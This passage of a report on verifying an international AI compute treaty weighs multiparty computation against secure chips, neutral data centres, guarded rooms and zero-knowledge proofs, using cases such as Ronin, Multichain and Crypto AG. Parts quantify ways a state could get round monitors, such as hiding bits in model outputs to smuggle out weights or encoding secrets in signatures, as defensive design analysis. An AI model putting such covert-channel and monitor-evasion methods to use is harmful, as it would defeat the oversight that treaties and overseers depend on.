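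Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had required only five signatures because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it required eight. An attacker inside Sky Mavis would then have needed three more validators, but any two offline validators could stop all withdrawals. Treaty members could also require more signatures for the key that signs verdicts, if they accept a greater risk that offline parties will block a verdict. They have less freedom with the secret figures. In the arrangement with seven computing parties, four shares restore a secret, and requiring more would leave too few points for multiplication.

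Adding validators helps only if different people control them. Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within three months, but Multichain already had 21 nodes when it failed.

### One flaw in many products

Separate owners can still depend on the same software. In August 2023, Fireblocks (2023), which sells MPC wallets itself, announced that it had found flaws in several widely used threshold-signature protocols. The flaws affected dozens of wallet providers, including Coinbase, Zengo and Binance, and could let an attacker recover an entire key that was supposed to exist only in shares. Those three companies had fixed their products by the time of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover ‘BitForge’ vulnerability affecting multiple crypto wallets* (2023).

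According to Blockworks' *Crypto wallets patch zero-day vulnerabilities to safeguard user funds*, two of the protocols were flawed in their published design, so a programmer who followed the design exactly would have reproduced the flaw. Multichain used one of the two. In December 2022, researchers found a separate flaw in Multichain's newer signing software that let one dishonest node recover the whole key, according to Verichains' *[VSA-2022-120] Multichain*.

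If A, B and N each write their own version of the treaty software, they avoid sharing programming mistakes. But they all have to run the same protocol, so they would share any mistake in its design. Running the check with two different protocols and comparing the verdicts would make a false verdict less likely, but a leak more likely, because an attacker who broke either protocol could read the figures. For secrecy, it is safer to choose one simple protocol and have both sides' cryptographers examine it for years.

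Break-ins at several parties may also become more likely, because the number of recorded software flaws has been rising for years. Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, but if that share stays the same, the number they exploit will grow at the same rate as the total.

A threshold magnifies such an increase. Suppose a treaty has three neutrals, and a bloc can read everything if it breaks into any two of them. If each neutral has a 10% chance of a break-in during a year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least two is

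3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If each neutral's chance doubles to 20%, the result rises to 10.4%, almost four times as high. If all three run the same software and a flaw in it compromises all of them at once, the result is 10% even without the doubling.

### A neutral company with secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made cipher machines for governments. From 1970, the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned it together and had it sell many customers machines whose codes the two services could break. More than 120 countries bought its products, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*. A Washington Post story in the Daily Herald lists Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican among the customers.

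The Swiss parliament's delegation for intelligence oversight, the GPDel, investigated after journalists exposed the operation in 2020. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), shows how hard it was to establish the truth even from inside Switzerland. In 1977, the company's former head of development told the federal police who owned the company and that it was weakening machines for export. The army's signals office wanted to examine a suspect machine, but didn't get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later, it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit didn't match the manual.

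The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. They traced its ownership to a foundation in Liechtenstein with German capital, but reported in 1995 that they couldn't identify the real owners.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but told the police that it had no sign of this. It was collecting details of the weak machines so that it could read other countries' messages too, and later did so with American consent. The GPDel found no evidence that any defence minister before 2019 knew about this, and concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

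Crypto AG's location in neutral Switzerland did not protect its customers. The GPDel thinks the location made the company more useful as a cover, because foreign buyers trusted Swiss firms. It also found that Swiss law in 2020 still allowed the Swiss intelligence service and a foreign one to jointly use a Swiss company to spy abroad.

A rigged supplier could defeat secret sharing even if N were honest. When B split its figure of 35 along the line 35 + 50x, it sent the share 85 to A and 84 to N. If A had secretly rigged the device that encrypts B's messages to N, A could read the 84, combine it with its own 85 and recover the 35. If A had instead rigged B's random number generator, it would know that the slope was 50 and could subtract that from 85 to get 35, without needing N's share.

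### Testing whether parties are independent

Treaty negotiators should therefore ask for separate evidence about each computing party's ownership, hosting, staff, suppliers and legal exposure.

| What should be separate | Evidence to ask for | What inspectors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Names of the final owners and funders | An owner hidden behind a foundation abroad |
| Hosting | Machines in the party's own building, and the contracts and recovery details for every account | Remote access that someone sets up after the visit |
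| Staff | A list of everyone who can log in or sign, with permissions that expire unless renewed | An official who sells a share |
| Suppliers | A list of chips, software, encryption devices and random number generators, compared across all parties | A flaw in the protocol that all of them run |
| Legal exposure | An analysis of which courts, police forces and intelligence services can compel the party, and any immunity it has | Secret orders and agreements between intelligence services |

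Anything that two parties have in common adds a possible coalition that the protocol must withstand. In the treaty with two allies in each bloc and three neutrals, N1 and N2 might rent servers from the same cloud company. If that company helps A's bloc, the bloc can combine its own two shares with those of N1 and N2, and four shares are enough to read everyone's figures. Three neutral bodies in one country have the same problem, because one government could order all of them to hand over their shares.

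Some current systems publish part of this evidence. The NEAR blockchain splits signing keys among several independent operators, lists the operators on a public page and generates the key shares without a central dealer. NEAR also reports how many operators run their nodes in protected areas of Intel chips. Running nodes this way gives outsiders useful information about the software on each machine, but it makes Intel a shared supplier for several operators. A flaw in those chips could remove this protection from all of them at once, leaving only the split key as a safeguard.

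### How much inspection would have helped

Defenders of MPC can reply that none of these systems had treaty inspectors. Multichain and Ronin were start-ups in a hurry, and Crypto AG deliberately deceived its customers. States that distrust each other would examine a verification system much more closely.

This reply works for Multichain, where an inspector with the right to see hosting contracts would probably have found Zhaojun's account in a day. It also works for half of the Ronin case, since a routine review of permissions should have found the one nobody had removed. Inspection would have done less to stop the attackers from deceiving an employee. A treaty would attract attackers at least as capable, working for governments that want rival states' secrets.

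The reply is weakest for Crypto AG. The Swiss police had legal powers over the company and an informant from its management, but still failed to establish who owned it. International inspectors would often have less access, and the host country's intelligence service might again have a reason to mislead them.

However, inspection seems to have protected one of the company's customers. The GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who had their own experts and could test the machines and influence their design. This doesn't prove that the tests worked, because the owners may simply not have wanted to provoke the host country. The Swiss also had secret information about which machines were weak. Another Swiss manufacturer did sell the government insecure devices. The GPDel concluded that the state could be confident only in suppliers that develop and build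 their equipment in Switzerland.

Each treaty member could apply that rule to its own machine, but N's machine holds shares of everyone's secrets and can't be domestic for both A and B. N could instead keep its share split across three machines, one built in A, one in B and one in a third country, and have them compute jointly. A hidden weakness in the machine from A would expose only a piece of N's share. The inspectors would still have to make sure no single administrator at N could log in to all three.

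## Design studies: getting true figures into the computation

If A uses 40 units but enters 20, a real total of 75 will pass as "within the cap", even if A, B and N run the protocol correctly. Something outside the protocol has to ensure that the figures match actual chip use. Arms-control engineers faced a similar problem decades ago when they designed sensors for use on a rival's territory.

### Sensors on a rival's territory

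Suppose B wants to place a seismometer in A to detect forbidden nuclear tests. B fears that A will alter the readings, and A fears that the instrument will send B more than seismic data. If B then reports a test, C can't tell whether A exploded a bomb or B invented the reading.

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons and treaty monitoring equipment for the US government. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes the solution Sandia reached after nearly two decades. It chains several authentication channels, one from each party, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed.

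With today's digital signatures, A, B and C could each install a signing device in the station. A reading would count only with all three signatures, so forging one would take all three parties. The data need not be secret, so A can read every message before it leaves the station. If A later claims somebody stole its key, the signatures from B and C still support the reading.

Simmons assumed from the start that the sensor works properly. If A runs a second cable around a power meter, the meter will sign an accurate reading that leaves out the power in that cable. The stations that monitor the nuclear test ban therefore combine signatures with other protection. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) lists locked vaults, switches that report an intrusion along with the seismic data, and comparison of each station's signals with those of the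 others. An earthquake reaches many stations, so a falsified record stands out. AI data centres have no natural equivalent, but a treaty can create one by comparing figures from the operator, the electricity company and the chip seller. States could also add signing hardware late, since Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* showed that it works in existing monitoring systems as well as new ones.

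Simmons also discovered a danger to the state that hosts the sensors. In a "missile shell game", a state moves missiles among many silos, and its rival may learn how many silos are occupied but not which ones. According to *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons found that a protocol for this game could carry hidden messages. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

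Some signatures can carry messages like that. With a Schnorr signature, for example, a device built by B could keep changing the one-time number until the signature's last digits encoded part of A's secret. A treaty meter should therefore use signatures like drand's, which give the device no such choice.

### Hashing everything that leaves the building

AI data centres produce far more data than seismometers, and the data is secret. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to put a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. If A is the prover and B the verifier, it works like this:

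1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet where A could hide a message, such as port numbers and padding. It uses fixed values or random numbers that A and B generate together, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.
2. A processor that B trusts hashes the contents of the packets.
3. Only the hashes go to B, over an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives A a copy of the same light, and A recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic.
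4. A stores the traffic. B can later pick hashes at random, and A must produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility.

A doesn't need to trust B's processor, because A sees everything that processor sends and knows what the hashes should be. B doesn't need to trust any processor of A's to compute the hashes. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical components. This is attractive, according to MIRI's system overview, because researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

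These taps record what enters and leaves a data centre, not how much computing happens inside, so A could train a forbidden model and leave it in the building. The design is meant to stop A from getting the results out, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate how well it would work. The largest remaining leak is in the answers of A's own AI models, where small rounding differences would let A hide about 0.1 bits per token without failing a check. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reproducing the answers bit for bit would prevent most of this leakage. By faking hardware failures, A could leak only about a kilobit a day.

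*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring the leak. B picks an output at random, and A shows how well a permitted computation predicts it. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message in the output.

Nobody has yet tested the full device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration model, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* already explores designs for the device's hashing component.

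### Counters, power meters and inspectors

A counter inside each chip would measure compute more directly. NVIDIA's H100 chips already count their operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware that a state could tamper with. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes more secure designs, including a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

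Power meters can be added to existing data centres, but the number of operations is hard to work out from the electricity used. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may achieve anything from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software. One of their solutions is to count the hours chips were active and assume the operator did its declared work efficiently.

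Suppose A declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 50% of that speed, the run takes 5.6 million chip-hours. If the meters record 7 million active chip-hours, 1.4 million remain unexplained. But if A's software reached only 40%, the run took 6.9 million chip-hours, which explains nearly all of the gap, and A is innocent. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

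Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and take some of the sensors apart. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips between visits to show that nobody adds, removes or modifies any.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. These are the ratings most relevant to a compute cap:

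| Source of evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for recognising AI work | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Takes many people and isn't continuous |
| Chip registry | Near-term | A registered chip may have moved |
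| Location checks based on signal delay | Near-term in software, needs research in hardware | A state might build equipment to fake the location |
| Operation counters on chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Proof of what a training run did | Needs research and development | No provably secure and efficient protocol |

The taxonomy does not rate network taps or joint verdicts. It rates "multiparty cryptographic control" as speculative, but the term refers to requiring several states to sign a training run before it can start. Even the ratings for power monitoring need caution, because Ansari found no published study of how often it raises false alarms.

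### From a signed reading to a share

A trustworthy meter isn't enough, because A could receive a signed reading of 6 and then split 5 into shares instead. B and N need to check that the shares were made from the signed reading, without learning the reading itself.

The meter should therefore sign a commitment to the reading. B and N can then check the signature openly, with almost no computation. If the meter signed the bare reading, they would have to verify the signature on shares, including its elliptic-curve arithmetic. The commitment also needs a random mask, or B could find the reading by trying possible values, as it could with hashed serial numbers. A should choose the mask and recompute the commitment before it leaves the building, so that the meter can't hide a message in it.

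The three parties could then check the commitment inside the joint computation. A secret-shares the reading and the mask, the parties hash them on shares, and they continue only if the result matches the signed commitment. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) uses this order in a general protocol, with commitments to the individual shares. The parties must hash exactly the data they will compute on. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* points out that a model's owner could otherwise declare the hash of the approved weights and load a different model.

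Hashing on shares is slow because ordinary hash functions scramble individual bits. SHA-256, a widely used standard, processes each block of 64 bytes in 64 steps. Each step contains seven additions of 32-bit numbers, which take 31 joint multiplications apiece, and two logic functions, which take 64 together. That makes

64 × (7 × 31 + 64) = 17,984,

and the remaining additions bring the total to about 22,700. Each multiplication involves single bits, so a party sends less than 3 kilobytes per block. The delay matters more. Every step has to wait for the one before, and carrying digits across a 32-bit sum takes several rounds. With six rounds per step, one hash needs 384 rounds, or 77 seconds between continents, whereas the comparison with the cap takes about 2. The reports of a thousand data centres can go through together, so a compute cap remains practical.

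Model weights are a bigger problem. A model with 387 billion weights at two bytes each fills 12 billion blocks. Hashing them on shares would require each party to send about 34 TB, over a hundred times what the matrix products in a 2,048-token check require.

Some newer hash functions suit MPC better. Poseidon uses additions and multiplications of large numbers instead of bit logic, and it can hash two numbers with about 240 multiplications in under 200 rounds. But cryptographers have had far less time to look for weaknesses in it than in SHA-256.

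Pedersen commitments, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, avoid hashing altogether. In this small example, the parties multiply modulo 23 and do the arithmetic on readings and masks modulo 11. The meter commits to the reading 6 with the mask 3 by computing 4⁶ × 9³, which is 9. A splits the reading along the line 6 + 2x and the mask along 3 + 5x. It also publishes a commitment to the two slopes, 4² × 9⁵, which is 13. Each party can now check its own shares against the two public numbers:

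| Party | Share of reading | Share of mask | Result from the shares | Result from the public numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (x = 1) | 8 | 8 | 4⁸ × 9⁸ = 2 | 9 × 13 = 2 |
| B (x = 2) | 10 | 2 | 4¹⁰ × 9² = 3 | 9 × 13² = 3 |
| N (x = 3) | 1 | 7 | 4¹ × 9⁷ = 16 | 9 × 13³ = 16 |

If A had split a 5 using 5 + 2x, B would have received 9 instead of 10, and its shares would have given 18 instead of 3. The computing parties don't need to exchange any messages for the check.

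Its weakness is that 9 equals 4⁸ modulo 23. If A knows this, it can open the same commitment as a 5 with the mask 10, because 4⁵ × 9¹⁰ is also 9. Nobody is publicly known to be able to find that exponent for numbers of realistic size, but a large quantum computer could. The reading would still be secret, because every possible reading fits the commitment with some mask, but A could lie about it. Most systems now build these commitments on elliptic curves, so if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 extend to those curves, that danger could be much closer.

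If an existing meter or network tap supports only ordinary hashes, A can prove in zero knowledge that the hash and a Pedersen commitment were computed from the same reading. A can do the 22,700 multiplications on its own machine without exchanging messages, and B and N only have to check the proof.

A new meter could make the task easier still by splitting the reading into shares and signing each one. A would choose the slope, so a rigged random number generator in the meter couldn't expose the reading. A would also check the shares before they left. B and N would each verify one ordinary signature. This works well for fixed reports to known computing parties, but it doesn't help with records that A committed to before anyone planned a joint computation.

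The parties also need to detect missing reports. A theoretical paper, *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* (2023), includes a computation that first checks signed credentials and aborts unless exactly the expected number are valid. A treaty could apply the same rule to its list of meters, so that A can't leave out a busy site.

### One false report among ten

Suppose A has ten declared data centres with 10,000 chips each, and the treaty allows it 50 million chip-hours of training a month. Nine sites use 5 million each and report it truthfully. The tenth uses 7 million but reports 4 million. The joint computation produces a total of 49 million and a verdict that A is within its cap, although the real total is 52 million.

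A signed power reading would reveal a discrepancy. A busy H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. If an idle one draws 0.3 kilowatts, 4 million busy chip-hours and 3.2 million idle ones should take about 5 gigawatt-hours, but the meter shows 7.1. The parties can use secret shares to compare each site's reading with its report, which takes one extra comparison per site in the same messages. They could reveal the name of the suspicious site, or only that A has one.

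The operator might reply that the other 3 million chip-hours went into answering users' questions, which the treaty allows. Unlike the meter, the network taps can settle this. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, those chip-hours would have produced about 22 trillion tokens. Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each streamed token at about 200 bytes, so more than 4 petabytes should have left the building. If the taps recorded only a small fraction of that, the explanation is false.

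A could send meaningless data to fill the gap, but three in every seven of the site's busy chip-hours would then have false records. Ten random checks, weighted by chip-hours, would include at least one of them 99.6% of the time. A could also power some chips through an unmetered cable, but inspectors might find the cable, and the grid company's figures for the site might show the extra power. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that states can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. The grid company's figures would not include power from a generator on the site.

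Smaller lies at every site are harder to catch. If the parties tolerate errors of 10%, A could hide half a million chip-hours at each of ten sites, or 5 million in total. The parties should also add up the ten discrepancies on shares and test the sum. If honest errors are independent and typically a quarter of a million per site, they partly cancel and add up to only about 0.8 million, so a gap of 5 million would stand out. Errors with a common cause don't cancel. For example, if all of A's chips use less power than B assumed, every site will be off in the same direction.

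### Data centres that nobody declares

None of this evidence covers a site that A keeps off the list, and no protocol can include a figure that nobody supplies. A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips would have 72 million chip-hours available each month, more than A's entire allowance.

Satellites can find many of the larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that data centres with at least 10,000 H100-class chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, chiefly because of their cooling equipment. A 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. If a state does try to conceal a site, they can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find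 smaller sites.

Tracking chips from the factory could prevent new hidden sites, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

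Smuggling shows how records can differ from reality. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power. Some of these chips may be in data centres that China would declare under a treaty, so the estimate doesn't measure hidden capacity.

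One case in the report resembles the registry check on sold and installed chips. According to press reports, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Like this comparison, a joint computation could at most reveal a gap, not locate the missing chips.

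Finding the chips would then depend largely on people. A large secret site needs builders, suppliers, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, so their employer can't tell who reported something. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. A small, loyal team would be harder to penetrate, and AI may reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

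MPC could help B use its intelligence without exposing its sources. B would enter a list of suspected sites, A would enter its declared sites, and B would learn only which suspected sites were missing from A's list. A would not find out where B had been looking until B asked for an inspection. The treaty would have to limit the length of B's list, because B could otherwise enter every large building in A and map all the declared sites.

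## Design studies: joint computation against secure chips, neutral data centres and proofs

Once meters and network taps have fixed A's records, someone still has to check whether those records comply with the treaty. MPC is one way to do this. The states could also use a protected chip, a guarded data centre in a neutral country or a guarded room inside A's own data centre. Or A could run the check alone and publish a zero-knowledge proof.

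| Method | What A must trust to keep its secrets | What leaves A's site | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip, its maker and the maker's keys | The result, if the chip is in A | Little more than ordinary computing | On sale, but weak against states |
| Neutral data centre | The host state, the guards and the machines inside | Encrypted records | Ordinary computing plus a secure building | No known example |
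| Guarded room | The guards, the walls and some simple optical parts | Hashes and the result | Three times ordinary computing, on a small sample | Draft design |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and A's own software | The proof | Very roughly 50 times ordinary computing in the fastest systems | Prototypes for running models, early research for training |
| MPC | The computing parties not to collude beyond the threshold | Shares of the records | Seconds for totals, at least 1,000 times ordinary computing for large models | In use for totals, experimental for models |

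### Trusting the chip maker

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 starts with a secret key that the maker burns into each chip. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware. It then produces a signed report of what it is running, and a protected area of the server's main processor verifies it. A and B can compare the report with the program they both read beforehand, and send their encrypted data only if the two match.

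The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. According to Harack, they inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them revealing its data to the others. B would want the same arrangement to run a secret test on A's secret model. Harack thinks AI companies and their overseers could use the approach at scale today. But the participants were cooperating, so the demonstration is evidence that the software works but doesn't show whether the chips would survive an attack by one of them. Harack's warning about a determined attack by the United States or China still applies.

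According to Harack and colleagues, NVIDIA did not design the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Under a treaty, the attacker may own the building where the chips are kept. If A extracted the key from one of its chips, it could sign reports about programs that never ran. Harack and colleagues also cite evidence that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a chip using confidential computing. A treaty's own power meters could therefore leak data unless they report only coarse totals, such as one figure per hour.

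The chip's maker is also a problem. If A is the United States and B is China, B would have to rely on a company that A's government can compel, much as Crypto AG's customers unknowingly relied on its owners. Ansari adds that if the cryptography built into a chip becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip. Chips could need replacing soon if the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 affect the signatures these chips use.

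FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions of confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running frontier models with several terabytes of weights. It concludes that signed statements from inside a rival's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. Confidential computing still makes sense as an extra layer around MPC, as in the JOCONDE design.

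### A building that both sides guard

In Harack and colleagues' scheme, a neutral state or international body would control the neutral data centre, and nothing would enter or leave unless A and B both agreed. A could send its encrypted records there and deliver the keys separately, locked so that only one particular machine could read them. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory in an emergency.

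One variant would stop A from using a new model until it passes tests at the neutral site. Equipment in A's data centre encrypts the finished model under two keys, one from A and one from B, and A sends a copy to the site. If the model passes, B gives its key to A. A has paid for the training, so it has a strong reason to clear up any problem quickly. But B could invent problems to delay A's model.

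The neutral site allows human judgement, which is impossible in MPC because nobody can read a share. If the software gave an unclear answer, an assessor could examine part of the plaintext and signal one bit, perhaps with a flag visible from far outside. The assessor would remember what was in the files, so Harack and colleagues discuss restrictions ranging from a ban on working for any state or leading AI company to living for years in a monitored, isolated facility.

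They think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no public, robust solution to the security problems. As of their 2025 report, nobody believed that any civilian AI data centre could resist a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and they expected a fix to take years. The host could also seize the site by force. Several sites in different countries would make the treaty less dependent on one host, but each would be another place where an attacker might find A's secrets.

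### Three machines in one room

MIRI's system overview keeps the plaintext inside A's data centre. Naci Cankaya, its author, proposes a guarded room with no outside connections except a few controlled optical links. It contains at least three small clusters of machines, one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. They should have different suppliers and share as little code as possible. A check works as follows:

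1. B sends in the hashes of the records it wants to check over a one-way link.
2. A supplies the matching plaintext, and glass splitters copy it to all three clusters.
3. Each cluster confirms that the plaintext matches the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the treaty's rules.
4. The clusters compare their results. If all of them match, a short answer leaves the room, and A and B both receive a copy.

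B's machine handles A's secrets, but it can't send anything out unless A's machine has calculated the same answer. B could still try to hide a message in the timing or colour of the light that carries the answer. To prevent this, A's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the answer at a different time. B gets a copy of the new signal to check that A changed nothing else.

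Cankaya rejects the idea of a single chip that both sides trust. One reason is that researchers have hidden a malicious circuit by changing only the trace chemicals in the silicon. Even an electron microscope could hardly detect the circuit.

A small computer that B trusts is too slow to run a large model, but it can pass the work to ordinary AI chips without revealing the result A claimed. A rigged chip then can't copy that result and can match it only by doing the calculation.

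Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. The CIVET system analysed detector readings from warheads and showed inspectors only a pass or fail. It ran on simple hardware that they could examine fully, but an AI check needs far more complex machines. Nobody has built Cankaya's room, and the overview leaves open how to install and power it and whether every data centre needs one.

All three results must match, so A can block any check by making its machine disagree. The third machine's result can't overrule A, but it can indicate who is probably at fault. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise method that works for two machines if at least one is honest. Both machines commit to every intermediate result, and a binary search finds the first one that differs. For a computation of a billion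 steps, 30 comparisons are enough, and the parties then repeat only that step to identify the faulty machine.

The room is less suitable for a secret test because B's questions would have to enter it in plaintext, on A's territory, and A's machine would receive them too. A neutral site or MPC protects the questions better.

### Proofs that A produces alone

With a zero-knowledge proof, no machine that B controls ever touches A's plaintext. The proof systems exploit the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose A claims that multiplying the first two grids of numbers below gives the third:

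| | First grid | Second grid | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Bottom row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

B picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to combine the columns of the second grid, which gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Applying the first grid to 65 and 87 gives 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543. Combining the columns of the claimed product with the same 1 and 10 also gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543. If A had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553. For grids 16,384 numbers wide, B needs about 0.8 billion multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion.

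In a real proof, B doesn't see the grids. A commits to them, and a technique called sumcheck reduces the comparison to a few values that A opens. A uses a separate argument to show that it took the results of functions such as GELU from an agreed table. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), most of the computation goes into committing to the intermediate numbers, and there are about 600 billion of these when a 32-billion-weight model reads 16,384 tokens.

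Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. Solberg's Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast per weight and token. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which has proved runs of a much larger model.

| System | Weights | Tokens | Time on one graphics chip | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
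| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost 6.4 cents each at public prices, so 3,000 of them would cost about $190. But they leak a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model. A treaty would need something closer to FlashProve. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but tests less strictly whether the model would have chosen each one.

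Even the old speed was useful for random checks. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips running zkLLM could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, even in a fleet of 200,000 chips. A single H100 could produce about 9,400 proofs a day at FlashProve's speed, although on shorter texts.

One difficulty remains, which is that all three systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions as they go. Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A would therefore have to serve its users with the whole-number version, or B would receive valid proofs about a slightly different model than the one A runs. Imitating the chips' rounding inside a proof is still an open problem, according to MIRI's overview.

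In Anchuri and colleagues' main method, the prover commits to all of a model's intermediate values, and the verifier checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, it reveals the values along those paths, and the security argument mainly covers the case where the prover has swapped in a substantially different model.

Training is harder to prove than running a model because it takes many steps, each of which depends on the last. Allen and colleagues describe Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive steps. They also describe ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask further questions about either. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds of proving time for a 512-token check on a model with 13 billion weights. Committing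 to the weights takes roughly another half hour. At that proving rate, covering a batch of 4 million tokens would take about 12 days on the same equipment, so B could check only a small part of a long run.

### When a proof makes MPC unnecessary

If the treaty gives each state its own cap, A can prove compliance without handing out any shares. In the earlier example, a Pedersen commitment hid a reading of 6 with a mask of 3 in the number 4⁶ × 9³, which is 9 modulo 23. If a second meter reads 2 and A chooses the mask 4, the second commitment is 4² × 9⁴, which is 4 modulo 23. Anyone can multiply the two commitments to get 36, or 13 modulo 23. This equals 4⁸ × 9⁷ modulo 23, which is a commitment to the total of 8.

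A must then prove that the hidden total is at or under the cap. It commits to the binary digits of the difference between the cap and the total, proves that each digit is 0 or 1, and proves that together they encode the difference. If the total were over the cap, the difference would be negative and would wrap round to a number too large to fit in the permitted number of digits. An ordinary computer can produce and check such a proof in well under a second.

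This protects A better than three-party MPC does, because B and N hold nothing they could pool. B takes on the risk instead, because A could lie about its total if it broke the mathematics underlying Pedersen commitments.

MPC is therefore most useful for rules that combine secrets from several states. Examples are the combined cap, a rule that A may use at most 20% more compute than B, and a comparison between a foreign seller's list of chips and A's own.

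### Copying a secret or splitting it

In Cankaya's room, every machine gets the whole secret, and the walls keep it from getting out. MPC gives each machine only a share of the secret, but those shares leave A for good. Copying the secret to every machine is much faster, because the machines compare only their final answers. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), this avoids nearly all the communication that makes up a large part of MPC's overhead.

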